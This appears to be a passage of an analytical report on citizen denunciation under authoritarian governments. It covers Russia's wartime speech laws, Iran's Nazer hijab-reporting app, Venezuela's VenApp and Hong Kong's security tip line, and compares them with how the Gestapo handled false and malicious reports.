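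Local governments pay about 85 per cent of the cost of domestic security, and many are short of funds. What they cut may show whether machines have become a cheap replacement for people. If so, these governments should keep the machines and cut staff. Pei expects them to cut the technology first, because cameras and networks need constant cleaning, repair and upgrading, while most information officers work for nothing.

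## Russia since 2022: mass reporting and serial denouncers

In China the party and the police recruit most informers, but in Russia many people have volunteered since the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They report neighbours, teachers and strangers on the internet, and a few say they do it hundreds of times a year.

### The laws on "discrediting" the army and "false information"

In March 2022 Russia made it an offence to publicly "discredit" its armed forces and a crime to spread "false information" about them. A first act of discrediting is an administrative offence, normally punished with a fine. Anyone a court has already fined can face a criminal charge for doing it again. The basic maximum sentence for this crime rose from three to five years in prison in 2023, according to *Enemies, Not Criminals* (2026), a report by the Russian human rights project Political Prisoners Memorial.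 The most serious "false information" offences carry up to 15 years.

Courts have interpreted "public" very broadly. In May 2023 Andrey Balaban, from the island of Sakhalin, was drinking at home with his partner and told her what he thought of the war. She recorded him and went to the police. A court fined him 30,000 roubles (about $340 at the time) for public discrediting, on the grounds that neither she nor her child was his relative. The news outlet Verstka collected his case along with many others, as summarised in The New Times' *«Verstka»: Over three years of war, more than 9,500 administrative cases* (2025).

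Court rulings often do not help people work out what they may say. *Loyalty Under Duress* (2026), a study by the Regional Center for Human Rights, covers 1,529 cases from occupied Crimea under the ban on "discrediting" the army. The courts published 1,233 of the rulings, and nearly a third of these omit some or all of what the accused said or did. Russia's Constitutional Court has not narrowed the ban either. On 30 May 2023 it refused to consider thirteen challenges, as Richter's *Resolution of the Constitutional Court on the ban on "discrediting the Army"* (2023) explains.

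By 1 December 2025, Russian courts had heard 12,019 administrative and 227 criminal cases of discrediting, according to NeMoskva's *Fear Statistics. Part 1* (2025). Convictions for "false information" are rarer but rose from 14 in 2022 to 90 in 2024. *Eight to one* (2023), by the human rights group OVD-Info, counted more than 500 discrediting cases that courts had dismissed or returned to the police in the law's first ten months.

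### Where people send their reports

Officials began asking for reports almost as soon as the laws took effect. In March 2022 the regional government of Kaliningrad used the emergency alert system to text residents a link to a Telegram bot, an automated account that receives messages, and asked them to name people spreading "fake" news about the war. Chevtayeva (2022), in *Russians denounce opponents of Ukraine war*, describes a flood of reports in what had been a relatively quiet region. Journalists found similar bots in six other regions, including Moscow. OVD-Info reported that a Telegram channel in Adygea, in the south, published a list of alleged traitors with their photos, addresses and phone numbers.

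People can also write to the police, prosecutors, the Federal Security Service (FSB) or Roskomnadzor, the state media regulator. In 2023 Roskomnadzor added an online form for reporting material about LGBT people. Those who don't want to write a report can pay a company to do it. The journalist Dina Karpitskaya tested one such company for the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*. It offered to search the target's social media accounts and, for a fee, to make the person run around police stations and other offices. *Denunciation of Some Russians by Others has Tripled Over the Last Year* (Goble, 2026) summarises her article.

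Some Telegram channels organise their followers to report people. They publish a target's contact details and social media links, with a complaint template and instructions on where to send it. They often also encourage followers to harass the target. In Crimea, a channel named "Crimean SMERSH" after Stalin's wartime counter-intelligence service publishes the personal data of people it considers disloyal, along with videos of some of them being beaten or made to "repent".

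### What the totals count

Published totals of reports in Russia vary widely because they count very different things. Roskomnadzor received nearly 300,000 in 2022, according to The Moscow Times. Goble gives 86,000 for 2024 and 252,000 for 2025. If these figures are comparable, reports nearly tripled in 2025 but remained below their 2022 level. The FSB's hotlines received another 146,557 calls in 2025, according to FSB figures cited in Charter 97's *Russians Handed Over 150 Thousand Denunciations Against Each Other To The FSB* (2026).

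The news outlet iStories counted about 3,500 denunciations and posts urging others to write them, including only what it could find in public. Of these, 2,623 concerned anti-war statements and 487 LGBT issues, according to NeMoskva's breakdown. The New Times' *Since the beginning of last year, Z-activists have written at least 350* (2025) reports a later count by the outlet "Caution, News", which covers only five prominent pro-war activists and groups.

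| Source of the count | Period | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roskomnadzor | 2022 | nearly 300,000 | Reports received |
| Roskomnadzor | 2024 | 86,000 | Reports received |
| Roskomnadzor | 2025 | 252,000 | Reports received |
| FSB | 2025 | about 146,600 | Calls to its hotlines |
| iStories | February 2022 – May 2024 | about 3,500 | Public denunciations and calls for them |
| "Caution, News" | January 2024 – April 2025 | at least 350 | Public denunciations by five activists and groups |

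None of these totals is a number of people. Anonymous Telegram channels produced 92 per cent of the iStories total, and one of them, Mrakoborets, produced 2,417 posts, or about 70 per cent. If 1 per cent of its 5,600 followers had sent a complaint in response to each post, just 56 people could have generated about 135,000 complaints. If nobody had responded, there would have been none, and nobody outside the channel knows which is closer to the truth.

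The iStories count therefore shows that a few people do most of the public denouncing. It does not measure how many people denounce someone privately, because a neighbour who phones the police leaves no post for a journalist to find. The official totals include these people but do not separate them from serial denouncers.

Even for a single denouncer, the number of reports depends on how they are counted. Ekaterina Mizulina, a senator's daughter, heads the Safe Internet League, which ministries helped to found in 2011. iStories attributes 148 denunciations to her over about two years. The St Petersburg news site Paper attributes 3,915 reports to her and the League between the start of 2022 and November 2023. Mizulina says that most of the complaints the League receives come from schoolchildren and their parents. League staff review these complaints and its lawyers turn them into official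 statements, so some of the League's reports may have begun as a child's complaint.

### Do the reports cause the cases?

About 40 per cent of the 350 denunciations by prominent activists had some consequence, including at least 40 cancelled events, 15 apologies on camera and 30 criminal cases. This rate is high, but these activists choose well-known targets whom officials may already want to punish. The researcher Ilya Utekhin told iStories that the security services often use members of parliament to start investigations. A deputy can then say that his constituents asked him to write to the prosecutor.

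The case of Usman Baratov, a Moscow resident, shows how hard it is to tell whether denunciations cause a prosecution. Late in 2023, when egg prices had risen by more than half, he posted a picture of a chicken with a joke about bringing the "cocks" back from the front. Pro-Kremlin bloggers attacked him, and people complained to prosecutors. A Telegram channel called Direct Action then asked its followers to report him to pro-government media. A few days later the authorities opened a criminal case against him for inciting hatred. Meduza, which published the iStories investigation in English, attributes his prosecution to Direct Action. But the authorities could have seen the bloggers' posts themselves, and the complaints may only have given them a convenient reason to act.

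Sometimes an officer writes the report. Paper identified 18 political cases in St Petersburg that were based on a report. Officers of the FSB, the police or the prosecutor's office had written 12 of these reports. Two came from Roskomnadzor and the ruling party, United Russia, and only four from ordinary citizens.

### "Anna Korobkova"

The best-known serial denouncer signs her letters Anna Korobkova. In autumn 2022 she wrote to the employer of the anthropologist Alexandra Arkhipova, demanding that Arkhipova be fired for giving an interview to the opposition channel TV Rain. Arkhipova studies denunciation, so she began to collect Korobkova's letters and correspond with her. By late 2024 Arkhipova had collected 74 of the letters.

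Arkhipova and the linguist Daniil Skorkin used these letters to look for their real author. They compared how often certain common words appeared in different texts, and found a close match with a Wikipedia article about Korobkova. The article's writer had access to official replies to her denunciations and had uploaded photographs taken with a camera model that only one earlier Russian contributor, the Yekaterinburg historian Ivan Abaturov, had used. Abaturov's own writing contained Korobkova's favourite phrases and some of her mistakes, and the BBC found that both had sent complaints from the same internet address. Abaturov told the BBC that it was mistaken. The evidence against him, set out in Meduza's *Anthropologist Alexandra Arkhipova and the BBC unmask the historian* (2024), is strong but circumstantial.

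Korobkova's totals do not agree. She told Arkhipova that she had sent 764 denunciations in the first year of the war, but told the BBC that she had sent 1,357 from February to September 2023 alone. If 764 is right, fewer than 400 people writing at her rate could have produced everything Roskomnadzor received in 2022.

Few of Korobkova's letters seem to have got anyone punished. In BBC's *Ukraine war* she claims 1,397 denunciations, six dismissals and 15 fines, or about one punishment for every 67 letters. She told Paper that this did not matter, and compared herself to a submarine, which sinks few ships but makes the enemy afraid to sail. Arkhipova agrees that the letters scare people, since friends of hers whom Korobkova reported now refuse to speak to any media.

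### Why other people report

Arkhipova divides denouncers into people who seek material, emotional or moral gain. She thinks ordinary citizens mostly seek emotional gain by getting the police to hurt someone they have quarrelled with. Members of the Telegram channels, by contrast, usually describe their work as a civic duty or say they are protecting children.

Arkhipova published one message from a resident whose neighbour played the television all night. The resident threatened to call the police and say that someone was playing Ukrainian songs at full volume, so that they would not ignore the call. Arkhipova argues that people who do not trust the police to deal with an ordinary complaint learn to allege political offences to get their attention. Members of the Red Column collective farm added political labels to their complaints in the 1930s for much the same reason.

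In January 2023, an exiled Russian programmer launched My Denunciation, a joke app made to look like the state's complaints portal so that people would send their reports there instead of to the police. It received more than 5,000 entries. Many condemned denunciation, but one in five, or about 1,000, was a sincere attempt to report a relative, friend or neighbour. The app's users were not a representative sample, so this share doesn't show how willing Russians in general are to report others.

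In March 2025 the Public Opinion Foundation, a pollster close to the government, asked Russians what they would report to the authorities. *The Red Terror Returns* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reports that 24 per cent said they would report negative comments about the army's actions in Ukraine, while 77 per cent would report a violent street fight. According to Russia.Post, only 14 per cent would report insults to the country's leaders, and 69 per cent would not.

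Respondents may have given the answers they thought a government-linked pollster wanted. Twenty-four per cent of Russian adults is more than 25 million people, but courts heard only about 12,000 administrative discrediting cases in almost four years. Most of those 25 million have probably never reported anyone for such a remark, although some may have made reports that the police ignored. The poll could still frighten people who take it literally into keeping quiet. If five people heard a remark and each independently had a 24 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 75 per cent, but the real risk is clearly much lower.

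Younger Russians seem less opposed to informing than older ones. In a 2024 survey by the independent Levada Centre, 80 per cent of people over 40 viewed denouncing neighbours negatively, compared with 55 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. Most of the remaining 18-to-24-year-olds were neutral.

### Two cases from report to verdict

One evening in January 2023, Shamsaddin Mamedov was going home with his cousin in the Siberian city of Nizhnevartovsk. In the lift he shouted "Glory to Ukraine" as a joke. A neighbour in a storage room by the entrance heard him and told him off when the doors opened. Mamedov went into his flat without answering. The neighbour told his wife, who called the police the next day. Two days later a court fined Mamedov 30,000 roubles.

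The musician and artist Sasha Skochilenko received a far harsher punishment. In 2022 she put anti-war messages on price tags in a St Petersburg supermarket, and an elderly woman complained. The authorities held Skochilenko in custody before her trial, and a court sentenced her to seven years in prison. Shop staff might have found the price tags anyway, but the police could hardly have learned of Mamedov's joke without his neighbours.

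### How many prosecutions began with a citizen?

In March 2022 Alexandra Baeva, the head of OVD-Info's legal department, said that denunciations seldom led to prosecution. In July Chevtayeva wrote that most of the cases then before the courts had begun with denunciations. In later counts, well under half of cases had begun that way.

Paper found 110 political cases in St Petersburg between March 2022 and November 2023. Of these, 18 (16 per cent) rested on a report, and ordinary citizens reported four (less than 4 per cent). Paper relied on announcements by the courts' press service, so it missed many minor cases, and it could not always find out how a case had started.

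Cases about spoken remarks are another guide to how many cases began with a report, since somebody has to hear the remark. Arkhipova's database had almost 500 of these among 6,900 cases, or 7 per cent, and she assumes that all of them began with a report. Verstka found 848 among about 6,800, or 12 per cent. These counts include some remarks that police officers heard themselves, especially those that drunk people shouted in the street, but they leave out citizens' reports of what people write online.

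The Crimean study has the most detailed figures. Witnesses' reports started 16.5 per cent of the cases with published rulings, and state bodies detected 78.4 per cent. But one court, at Armyansk, accounts for 486 of the 1,233 rulings. Officers search the phones of people entering Crimea from the Kherson region. This court hears the resulting cases, and almost none of them needed a denouncer. Excluding Armyansk, about 200 of the remaining 747 cases, or 27 per cent, began with a report.

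A reasonable estimate is therefore that citizens started 10 to 30 per cent of discrediting cases across Russia. The true share could be higher if police often leave tips out of the file, as the Gestapo did. Even so, it is probably far below the 73 per cent that Ruckenbiel found for unorganised dissent in and around Düsseldorf.

The most likely reason for the difference is that Russians write down so many of their opinions. About 80 per cent of the Crimean cases concern online activity, and in 69 per cent the court relied on records of officers examining websites, devices or documents. The social network VK must store users' messages and give them to law enforcement on request. Russian officers can therefore often read for themselves the kind of private remark that the Gestapo needed a guest to report.

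The number of reports also seems to have little effect on the number of prosecutions. Reports to Roskomnadzor nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, yet the total number of administrative discrediting cases has fallen every year since the law began. In Crimea, however, where the phone searches take place, such cases rose from about 190 in 2022 to about 520 in 2025.

Citizens probably matter even less in the most serious cases. By 2026, treason, terrorism and sabotage cases had become more common than prosecutions for speech, according to Political Prisoners Memorial. The FSB leads these investigations and also uses sting operations and fabricates cases. Of the 146,557 calls to its hotlines in 2025, it considered about 15,700 significant. After checking them, the authorities prosecuted 18 people for terrorism or sabotage, or about one for every 8,100 calls.

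## Apps and hotlines for reporting dissent: Iran, Venezuela and Hong Kong

The reporting systems in Iran, Venezuela and Hong Kong let people accuse someone from a phone, as do the Telegram bots that Russian regions set up in 2022. They differ mainly in who may send a report and how much happens automatically afterwards. In Iran, a single report can trigger an official warning within moments, while the Hong Kong police receive about 3,000 messages for every arrest.

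### Iran: reporting women by number plate

Iranian law requires women to wear a hijab, or headscarf, in public. In September 2022, Jina Mahsa Amini died in custody after police arrested her for allegedly breaking this law. Mass protests followed, and many women stopped wearing the hijab. Iran International reports that police had already begun sending car owners notices about hijab violations in their cars around 2019, and had asked citizens to report violations by text message.

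Nazer, a police app whose name means "overseer" in Persian, made this kind of reporting faster. FilterWatch (2024), which studies Iranian internet controls, obtained a copy and found that its users include vetted volunteers as well as police. Members of the public can apply to become "hijab monitors", according to the Alliance of Iranian Women's *Iran intensifies surveillance on women to enforce hijab law*. These monitors fall between denouncers and informers. Nobody orders them to accuse a particular woman, but the state chooses them and expects them to report repeatedly.

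The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also obtained the app. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025), the user selects a violation, such as "improper hijab" or "removal of hijab", and enters the place, date, time and number plate. The system flags the vehicle and immediately texts its registered owner. The Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) adds that the flag alerts the police and that the text threatens to impound the car if the owner ignores the warning. In September 2024 the police extended the app to women in taxis, ambulances and public transport.

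The Gestapo's denouncers usually knew the people they accused, but a Nazer user can report a stranger in traffic because the vehicle register supplies a name and phone number. The register identifies only the car's owner, who may not be the woman the user saw.

The texts could be hard to challenge. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) cites Iranian media reports that messages sent from March 2025 gave no time, place or evidence. Some women received one when they had not been out, and some messages went to male relatives.

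The register is useful to the police even without the app. A woman told Amnesty International (2024) about a man in plain clothes who spent his days near a mosque, writing down number plates and phoning the authorities. He reported her, and a Revolutionary Guards agent arrived on a motorbike, shouted at her to cover her hair and noted her registration number. She immediately received a text saying her car was marked for impounding. She said she had received five or six such texts in a year, and now tries not to park on busy streets and prefers taxis.

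After a car is flagged, cameras can find it. Police took one woman's car near an airport after a camera read the number plate and alerted them. Officers stopped another woman on a highway near Tehran, took her car and left her and her family there. To get a car back, women had to pay fees and wait for hours at a police station, sometimes with hundreds of others.

Police have confirmed that Nazer reports led to car seizures. In October 2024 the Tehran police chief said that, after "many inquiries", his force would release cars it had seized through the app. In June the police had announced the release of 8,000 cars impounded over the hijab, but they did not say how many of those cases began with a Nazer report. There is no published total of reports either, so it is unclear how much the volunteers contributed.

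Cameras probably produced far more warnings than volunteers did. Officials quoted by Amnesty International UK said that in the two months to 14 June 2023 the police sent almost a million texts to women whom cameras had recorded in their cars without a headscarf. The police also sent 133,174 texts ordering owners to take their cars off the road for a set time, and confiscated 2,000 cars. So they could already detect women in cars on a large scale without volunteers. They may have wanted volunteers because a fixed camera covers only one stretch of road and cannot easily film the back seat of a taxi.

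In 2024 the Iranian authorities also flew camera drones over the Tehran book fair and the island of Kish, and reportedly installed face recognition at the gate of a Tehran university. In April 2025 a city official announced another 15,000 cameras for Tehran. In Xinjiang the data platform often flagged people for officials to investigate. Iran's system can also work in the reverse order, where a person notices a woman and a machine then identifies her.

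FilterWatch found signs in Nazer's code that updates could let users report protests or alcohol as well.

The police seem to have largely stopped sending warnings after Iran's 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. DW's *Iranian women unveiled* (2025) reported in December that the texts had ended and the morality police had disappeared from the streets. This is consistent with the UN mission's evidence, in which the texts with known dates are from the previous spring. But the authorities kept the means to resume the warnings. They updated Nazer in October 2025, and the same month an official in Tehran announced plans to activate 80,000 trained people as volunteer hijab enforcers.

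In June 2026, RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* found that hijab rules had eased in everyday public places but still applied in government offices. According to Arab News' *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026), the authorities had eased enforcement to keep the peace, while hard-liners pressed for more enforcement. In August, government supporters formed a human chain in Qom to demand enforcement, and Iran International described renewed pressure on women. Anyone walking through Tehran could see women with uncovered hair, so a lack of information does not explain the government's restraint.

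### Venezuela: a complaints app used against protesters

President Nicolás Maduro launched VenApp in 2022 as a way to report power cuts, water leaks and medical emergencies. Context's *Venezuela's government turns to tech to curb election protests* calls it the only way to report problems with water and electricity supply, so people had a good reason to install it that had nothing to do with politics. The app also recorded the location of each problem, which helps a repair crew find a broken pipe but could equally help the police find a protest. DFRLab's *How the Venezuelan regime weaponized video and messaging apps to persecute dissidents* (2024) says its researchers warned of this in July 2024.

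At the end of that month, the electoral authority declared Maduro the winner of a presidential election amid allegations of fraud, and protests broke out. Maduro told Venezuelans that they could now use VenApp to confidentially report "criminals" who had attacked the people. The OIE Network (2024), a group of election observers, quotes him as promising to "go after them". The app gained a page for reporting *guarimbas fascistas*, or "fascist protests". Latin Times' *Venezuela's Maduro urges citizens to denounce each other through government app* (2024) describes users' screenshots that showed an option to enter protesters' names.

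Within hours, other users were posting instructions on how to report VenApp to the app stores. Apple and Google removed it on 31 July, but government supporters shared the installation file on Telegram and told people to send reports by WhatsApp instead. The app still worked for anyone who already had it, according to KVIA, an American television station. Context reported in August 2024 that the page for reporting protesters no longer loaded, so the removal and the public outcry may have done more than block new downloads.

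Amnesty International's *Venezuela* (2024) reports that thousands of people were arrested after the election, but nobody has shown how many of these arrests began with VenApp. The police had other sources. MOE (2024), a Colombian election-observation group, confirmed that Telegram channels were publishing protesters' personal data to help the authorities identify and detain them. The number of arrests therefore does not measure how many people reported someone through the app.

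The published numbers on VenApp's political use mostly measure publicity. Global Voices' *VenApp, the Chavista app co-opted for harassment in Venezuela* (2024) found that a video of Maduro promoting the app had more than 25,600 views by mid-August. Some viewers may have sent a report, but others were presumably opponents or journalists. An activist quoted by Context said the wider campaign had led to mass accusations among neighbours. This is plausible, but it does not show how many accusations were made through the app rather than through WhatsApp, Telegram or word of mouth.

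In October 2025 Maduro asked for a new VenApp feature that would let people report "everything they see, everything they hear", according to the European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA. It would extend reporting from street protests to private conversations, which a camera cannot record. American forces captured Maduro in January 2026. It is unclear whether the feature was finished or whether the government still collects political reports through the app. The EUAA cites a DFRLab study from March 2026 that still describes VenApp as a tool of "collective surveillance".

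### Hong Kong: 1.2 million messages and 394 arrests

Hong Kong's police opened a national security tip line in November 2020, four months after Beijing imposed a law against secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. Anyone can contact it by text message, email or the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong national security law* reports that the police said they would not collect personal details. More than 1,000 tips arrived within hours, and the total had passed 10,000 after a week. A government source said that some were repeats and others constructive, according to Leung's *Hong Kong's controversial national security law tip line gets 10,000 messages*.

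TVB News' *Security Chief* (2026) reports the latest published total, 1.2 million messages, which the security secretary, Chris Tang, gave in April 2026. The total shows that people use the line heavily but, like the Russian totals, it doesn't show how many people wrote in. China Daily puts the average at 590 messages a day.

Far fewer people have been arrested. A report on the Chinese business news site 每经网, *国家安全部：截至4月初 香港共有394人涉嫌危害国家安全被捕* (2026), says that by early April 2026 the authorities had arrested 394 people on suspicion of endangering national security, charged 208 and convicted 180. Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong police get over 380,000 national security tip-off messages* (2023) gives figures for the end of 2022, so two periods can be compared.

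| | To the end of 2022 | 2023 to early April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 380,000 | about 820,000 |
| Messages per year | about 177,000 | about 251,000 |
| Arrests | 236 | 158 |
| Arrests per year | about 94 | about 48 |

The annual number of messages rose by about 40 per cent while annual arrests fell by half. The most likely reason is that the police had already arrested many of the best-known opponents in the first two years, and others had left or gone quiet. In Russia, too, more tips did not bring more arrests.

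The Hong Kong Police Force does not publish how many arrests began with a tip, and says only that the messages have made "substantial contributions" to national security. Some cases clearly started in other ways. In July 2026 officers arrested five people in the Mong Kok district on suspicion of sedition after customs intercepted a shipment of books from overseas, according to the Hong Kong Information Services Department's *5 arrested under security law* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* notes that the police are making fewer of these arrests public, which will make it increasingly hard for outsiders to trace how cases begin.

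A separate counter-terrorism hotline, opened in June 2022, gives some idea of how many messages officers pursue. It had received over 28,000 messages by April 2024, and officers investigated 13 per cent of them further, or about 3,600, according to Global Times' *HK's counter-terrorism hotline receives over 28,000 messages, with 13% being further investigated* (2024). South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong anti-terrorism hotline receives 28,000 tip-offs* reports that the unit in charge gave no figures for arrests or convictions. If officers followed up the same share of national security messages, they would have pursued about 156,000, still roughly 400 for every arrest.

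A small staff could read the messages. At five minutes each, 590 messages a day would take about 49 hours, or one working day for six officers. Investigating even a small share of them would take much more work.

### How the design changes denunciation

| | Nazer | VenApp | Hong Kong tip line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Police and vetted volunteers | Anyone with the app | Anyone with a phone or email account |
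| Privacy of the reporter | The state vets its users | Maduro promised confidentiality | Police said they would not collect personal details |
| Content of a report | Violation, place, time and number plate | Protesters' names and location | Whatever the sender writes or attaches |
| Automatic matching | Number plate to registered owner | None known | None known |
| How people get access | Police website | App stores until July 2024, then shared files | Text message, WeChat or email |

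None of these channels is known to pay for ordinary reports, as mainland China's state security hotline does, or to tell informers what happened to the people they accused. A Nazer user can reasonably assume that the vehicle's owner has received a text, but someone who writes to the Hong Kong police may never learn whether anyone read the message.

Reporting someone by phone takes much less effort than visiting an office, so people who are only mildly annoyed may do it. Police in Hong Kong, a city of about 7.5 million people, now receive more messages in a month than the number of reports of hostile remarks the Gestapo counted in all of Germany in 1937. The figures are not directly comparable because the German one covers a single kind of offence, while the Hong Kong one includes repeats and probably a good deal of nonsense. But hundreds of people would probably not queue at a police station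 every day to make the same reports in person.

A phone can also record evidence on the spot. UN investigators found that Iranian women received police warnings after unknown people photographed them without headscarves. Courts convicted some women based on "pictures submitted by the police". Nazer is not known to require a photograph, so these pictures may have come through other channels. A picture is harder to deny than a neighbour's memory of a joke, and the person who took it may never have to testify.

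Someone who reports by phone can avoid being questioned. When someone came to the Gestapo in person, an officer could ask how he knew and whether he had quarrelled with the accused. The Hong Kong police have to make such checks after a message arrives, and they may not make them at all. Iran's police vet a volunteer once, and the system then sends warnings based on his reports alone. This is quick, but a vetted volunteer can still misread a number plate or pursue a grudge.

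Informers also leave an electronic trace. Nazer runs on Iran's state-controlled national network, which, according to FilterWatch, lets the government isolate and closely monitor the app's use. The police could presumably see which volunteers report often and which have stopped, which the Gestapo could not easily tell about the neighbours it relied on. A text message to the Hong Kong police likewise comes from a phone number, even if the police don't ask for the sender's name. Promises of confidentiality therefore protect informers mainly from the people they accuse, and only as long as the records stay secret. Many Stasi informers lost that protection when the archives opened.

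Private companies can obstruct some of these channels. Apple and Google made VenApp harder to get within days of Maduro's announcement, although no Venezuelan court or parliament had acted against it. They have less power over Nazer, because Iran's police distribute it through their own website. Hong Kong's tip line has no app of its own for them to remove.

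## False and malicious reports: how police coped with bad information

In July 1935 a man phoned the Düsseldorf Gestapo under a false name and said that a building worker was hiding a communist leaflet. Officers searched the worker's flat the same day, found the leaflet in a sofa and arrested him and his wife. Both insisted they had known nothing about it. The next day a man rang to say he had planted the leaflet out of revenge. He was the wife's lover, and he had written the leaflet himself and hidden it during a visit, hoping to get rid of her husband. He had not expected the Gestapo to arrest her as well. He gave himself up once he realised the police would soon identify him. According to Mann, a court sentenced him that year to two and a half years in prison for knowingly making a false accusation.

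The police seldom got such help from the culprit, and usually had to work out for themselves whether an accuser was lying, mistaken or telling the truth about someone he hated.

### True reports made out of spite

A malicious denunciation, meaning one made to harm someone for private reasons, can be true. German law punished people who knowingly made false accusations but generally left those who made true ones alone. Dörner points out that the two groups often had much the same motives. A woman who hated her husband could safely report him for listening to the BBC if he really did.

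Police can use a true report whatever the informer's motive. Bergemann argues that such reports let the authorities punish forbidden behaviour and also make other people more careful, since nobody wants to give an enemy something to report. Mann thought the many accusations made for private reasons in his Düsseldorf files showed that Heydrich's plan to mobilise loyal citizens had failed. He was right about loyalty, but the Gestapo could still get accurate information from people who cared nothing for Nazism.

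Some accusations were partly true. In September 1937 a local party leader in Düsseldorf gave the Gestapo two caricatures, one of Hitler. Their owner said they had been drawn in 1934 by a painter he knew, a "half-Jew" who constantly undermined the Third Reich. The Gestapo arrested the painter, who by then ran a thriving bar. After 12 days in custody he admitted that the drawings were his but said he had made them before the Nazis came to power. His accuser, a former friend and business partner, turned out to have been the lover of the painter's aunt. She had left him after he misused money, then testified against him in court.

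Witnesses confirmed that the accuser had a grudge against the painter, but the Gestapo still sent the case to the prosecutors, who considered a charge of high treason and then one of insulting Hitler before they dropped it. The painter also had to fend off an attempt to take away his licence. The accuser's motive was a good reason to doubt his claims about the painter, but the drawings were real.

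### Why most accusations of a rare offence are wrong

Even without malice, most reports will be wrong if the police are looking for a trait with a low base rate, meaning that only a small share of the population has it.

Suppose that a population of 1,000,000 includes 1,000 real opponents of the regime. Citizens report 30 per cent of the opponents and only 1 per cent of everyone else. The police then receive 300 correct names and 9,990 wrong ones, so only 2.9 per cent of the names are right:

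$$\frac{0.30 \times 1{,}000}{0.30 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 999{,}000} = \frac{300}{10{,}290} \approx 0.029$$

In this example, the public is 30 times as likely to report an opponent as anyone else, so it is quite good at recognising opponents. Most reports are still wrong because there are 999 other people for every opponent.

Checking the names takes a lot of police time. Mann found that a private quarrel could tie up a Gestapo officer for days before he realised it was irrelevant, and the files contain many angry notes about this. If each of the 10,290 names takes two eight-hour days to check, the total is about 165,000 hours, or 82 officers working full time for a year. They would spend about 550 hours for each real opponent.

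The Düsseldorf Gestapo could not have checked every name. According to Simon Miller's thesis on the office, its staff peaked in September 1941 at 349 people, including administrators, for a population of 4.1 million, or 85 per million. The checks would have taken nearly all their working time, and they also had to deport Jews and control forced workers.

A larger share of reports are correct when the offence is common. If 200,000 of the million people have told a forbidden joke and the reporting rates stay the same, the police get 60,000 correct names and 8,000 wrong ones, so 88 per cent are right. Reports about jokes could therefore be mostly right while reports about spies were mostly wrong, even if they came from the same neighbours.

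In Miller's sample of Düsseldorf files, private denunciations may have started 427 of the cases, but only 26 of these, or 6 per cent, revealed real evidence of conspiracy. Most of the denouncers had reported remarks and other minor offences rather than conspiracies, so this figure doesn't measure their accuracy. It does show how rarely the public led the Gestapo to an organised group. At least 253 files in the sample mention bad feeling between accuser and accused, in one case over who owned a ladder.

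### Checking the accusation

The Gestapo often arrested people before investigating them. In *Decree from the Chief of the Security Police*, Heydrich (1939) told officers to consult police files, interview witnesses and ask local party offices about a suspect's attitude and motives, but only once he was in custody. Mann found that the Gestapo detained a quarter of the people accused for personal reasons, and held them for three days on average.

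*"Polenfreundlichkeit" and Pettiness* (Weyland, 2024) examines dozens of wartime cases from the Ruhr in which people accused neighbours with Polish roots of being loyal to Poland. The accusers evidently expected the Gestapo to be interested, but officers often suspected a personal vendetta and did not take the accusation at face value.

Questioning people other than the accuser was a good way to expose a feud. In May 1937 a lodger in Düsseldorf complained that her landlords had cut off her electricity during the radio broadcast of the May Day celebrations because they opposed the regime. An officer questioned the couple at home, then spoke to five relatives and neighbours and learned that the landlords disapproved of the lodger's way of life and had given her notice. The prosecutor dropped the case against them and opened one against her for false accusation.

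A second, independent witness helps a great deal. If the police in the example above acted only on people whom two citizens had reported separately, they would identify 90 opponents ($0.30^2 \times 1{,}000$) and wrongly suspect about 100 other people ($0.01^2 \times 999{,}000$). Opponents would then make up 47 per cent of the suspects instead of 2.9 per cent, but the police would miss 910 of the 1,000 opponents.

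Neighbours are often not independent witnesses, though. In The Irish Times' *Careless whispers*, the historian Frank McDonough describes the case of Peter Holdenberg, a disabled 64-year-old bookseller in Essen. A neighbour said she had heard BBC programmes through his wall, and another neighbour supported her account. When the Gestapo questioned him in December 1942, Holdenberg called it a conspiracy. He said he had quarrelled with the first woman before and the second always took her side. He was found hanging in his cell that evening and died the next day.

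Police can also ignore anonymous reports, since they cannot question the informer or punish him for lying. The Gestapo did not always ignore them. In the leaflet case, the caller gave a false name, but officers still searched the flat within hours. Police can easily look for a leaflet in a sofa, but an anonymous letter about a remark gives them almost nothing to check. Few of the reports in Mann's sample were anonymous, but officers may have thrown others away without opening a file.

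### Complaints about the flood, and penalties for lying

Nazi leaders complained about denouncers from early on. In 1934 the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, told state governments to end denunciation because it was unworthy of the German people. Gellately notes in his review for Times Higher Education that Hitler complained Germany was turning into a land of denouncers and snoopers. In the first months of the war, Miller writes, Heydrich complained that the flood of reports threatened to overwhelm the Gestapo. He had once wanted a legal duty to denounce, but now opposed it.

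Heydrich's decree of 3 September 1939 ordered that people who made "unjustified and exaggerated reports" for personal reasons receive a serious warning or, if they had acted maliciously, be sent to a concentration camp. Under this wording, people with bad motives could escape punishment if their information was accurate.

In February 1941 Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, ordered its officers to examine the accuser's motives very closely when husbands and wives reported each other, so that they did not lock up an innocent person whose spouse wanted grounds for divorce. A letter from the justice ministry in August 1943 quoted an old German saying that the denouncer is the biggest scoundrel in the country.

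The threats were harsher than what happened to many accusers. In 1941 the director of a metals research institute in Düsseldorf accused one of his engineers of copying secret papers. The two were disputing the patent for a promising invention. The Gestapo filled two volumes of more than 100 pages each before it dropped the case. It then, unusually, wrote to tell the engineer that it had informed various people he was cleared. As far as Mann could tell, it did nothing to the director. Another accuser had turned a household quarrel into a political charge against a worker at an arms factory. In 1940 officers merely told the accuser to take such disputes to an arbitrator.

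Heavy penalties for false reports would have discouraged honest ones too. A woman who thinks she heard a foreign broadcast through a wall will probably keep quiet if a mistake might send her to a camp. Gellately argues that the regime sent mixed signals because it wanted to control so much of people's lives that it preferred too many tips to too few.

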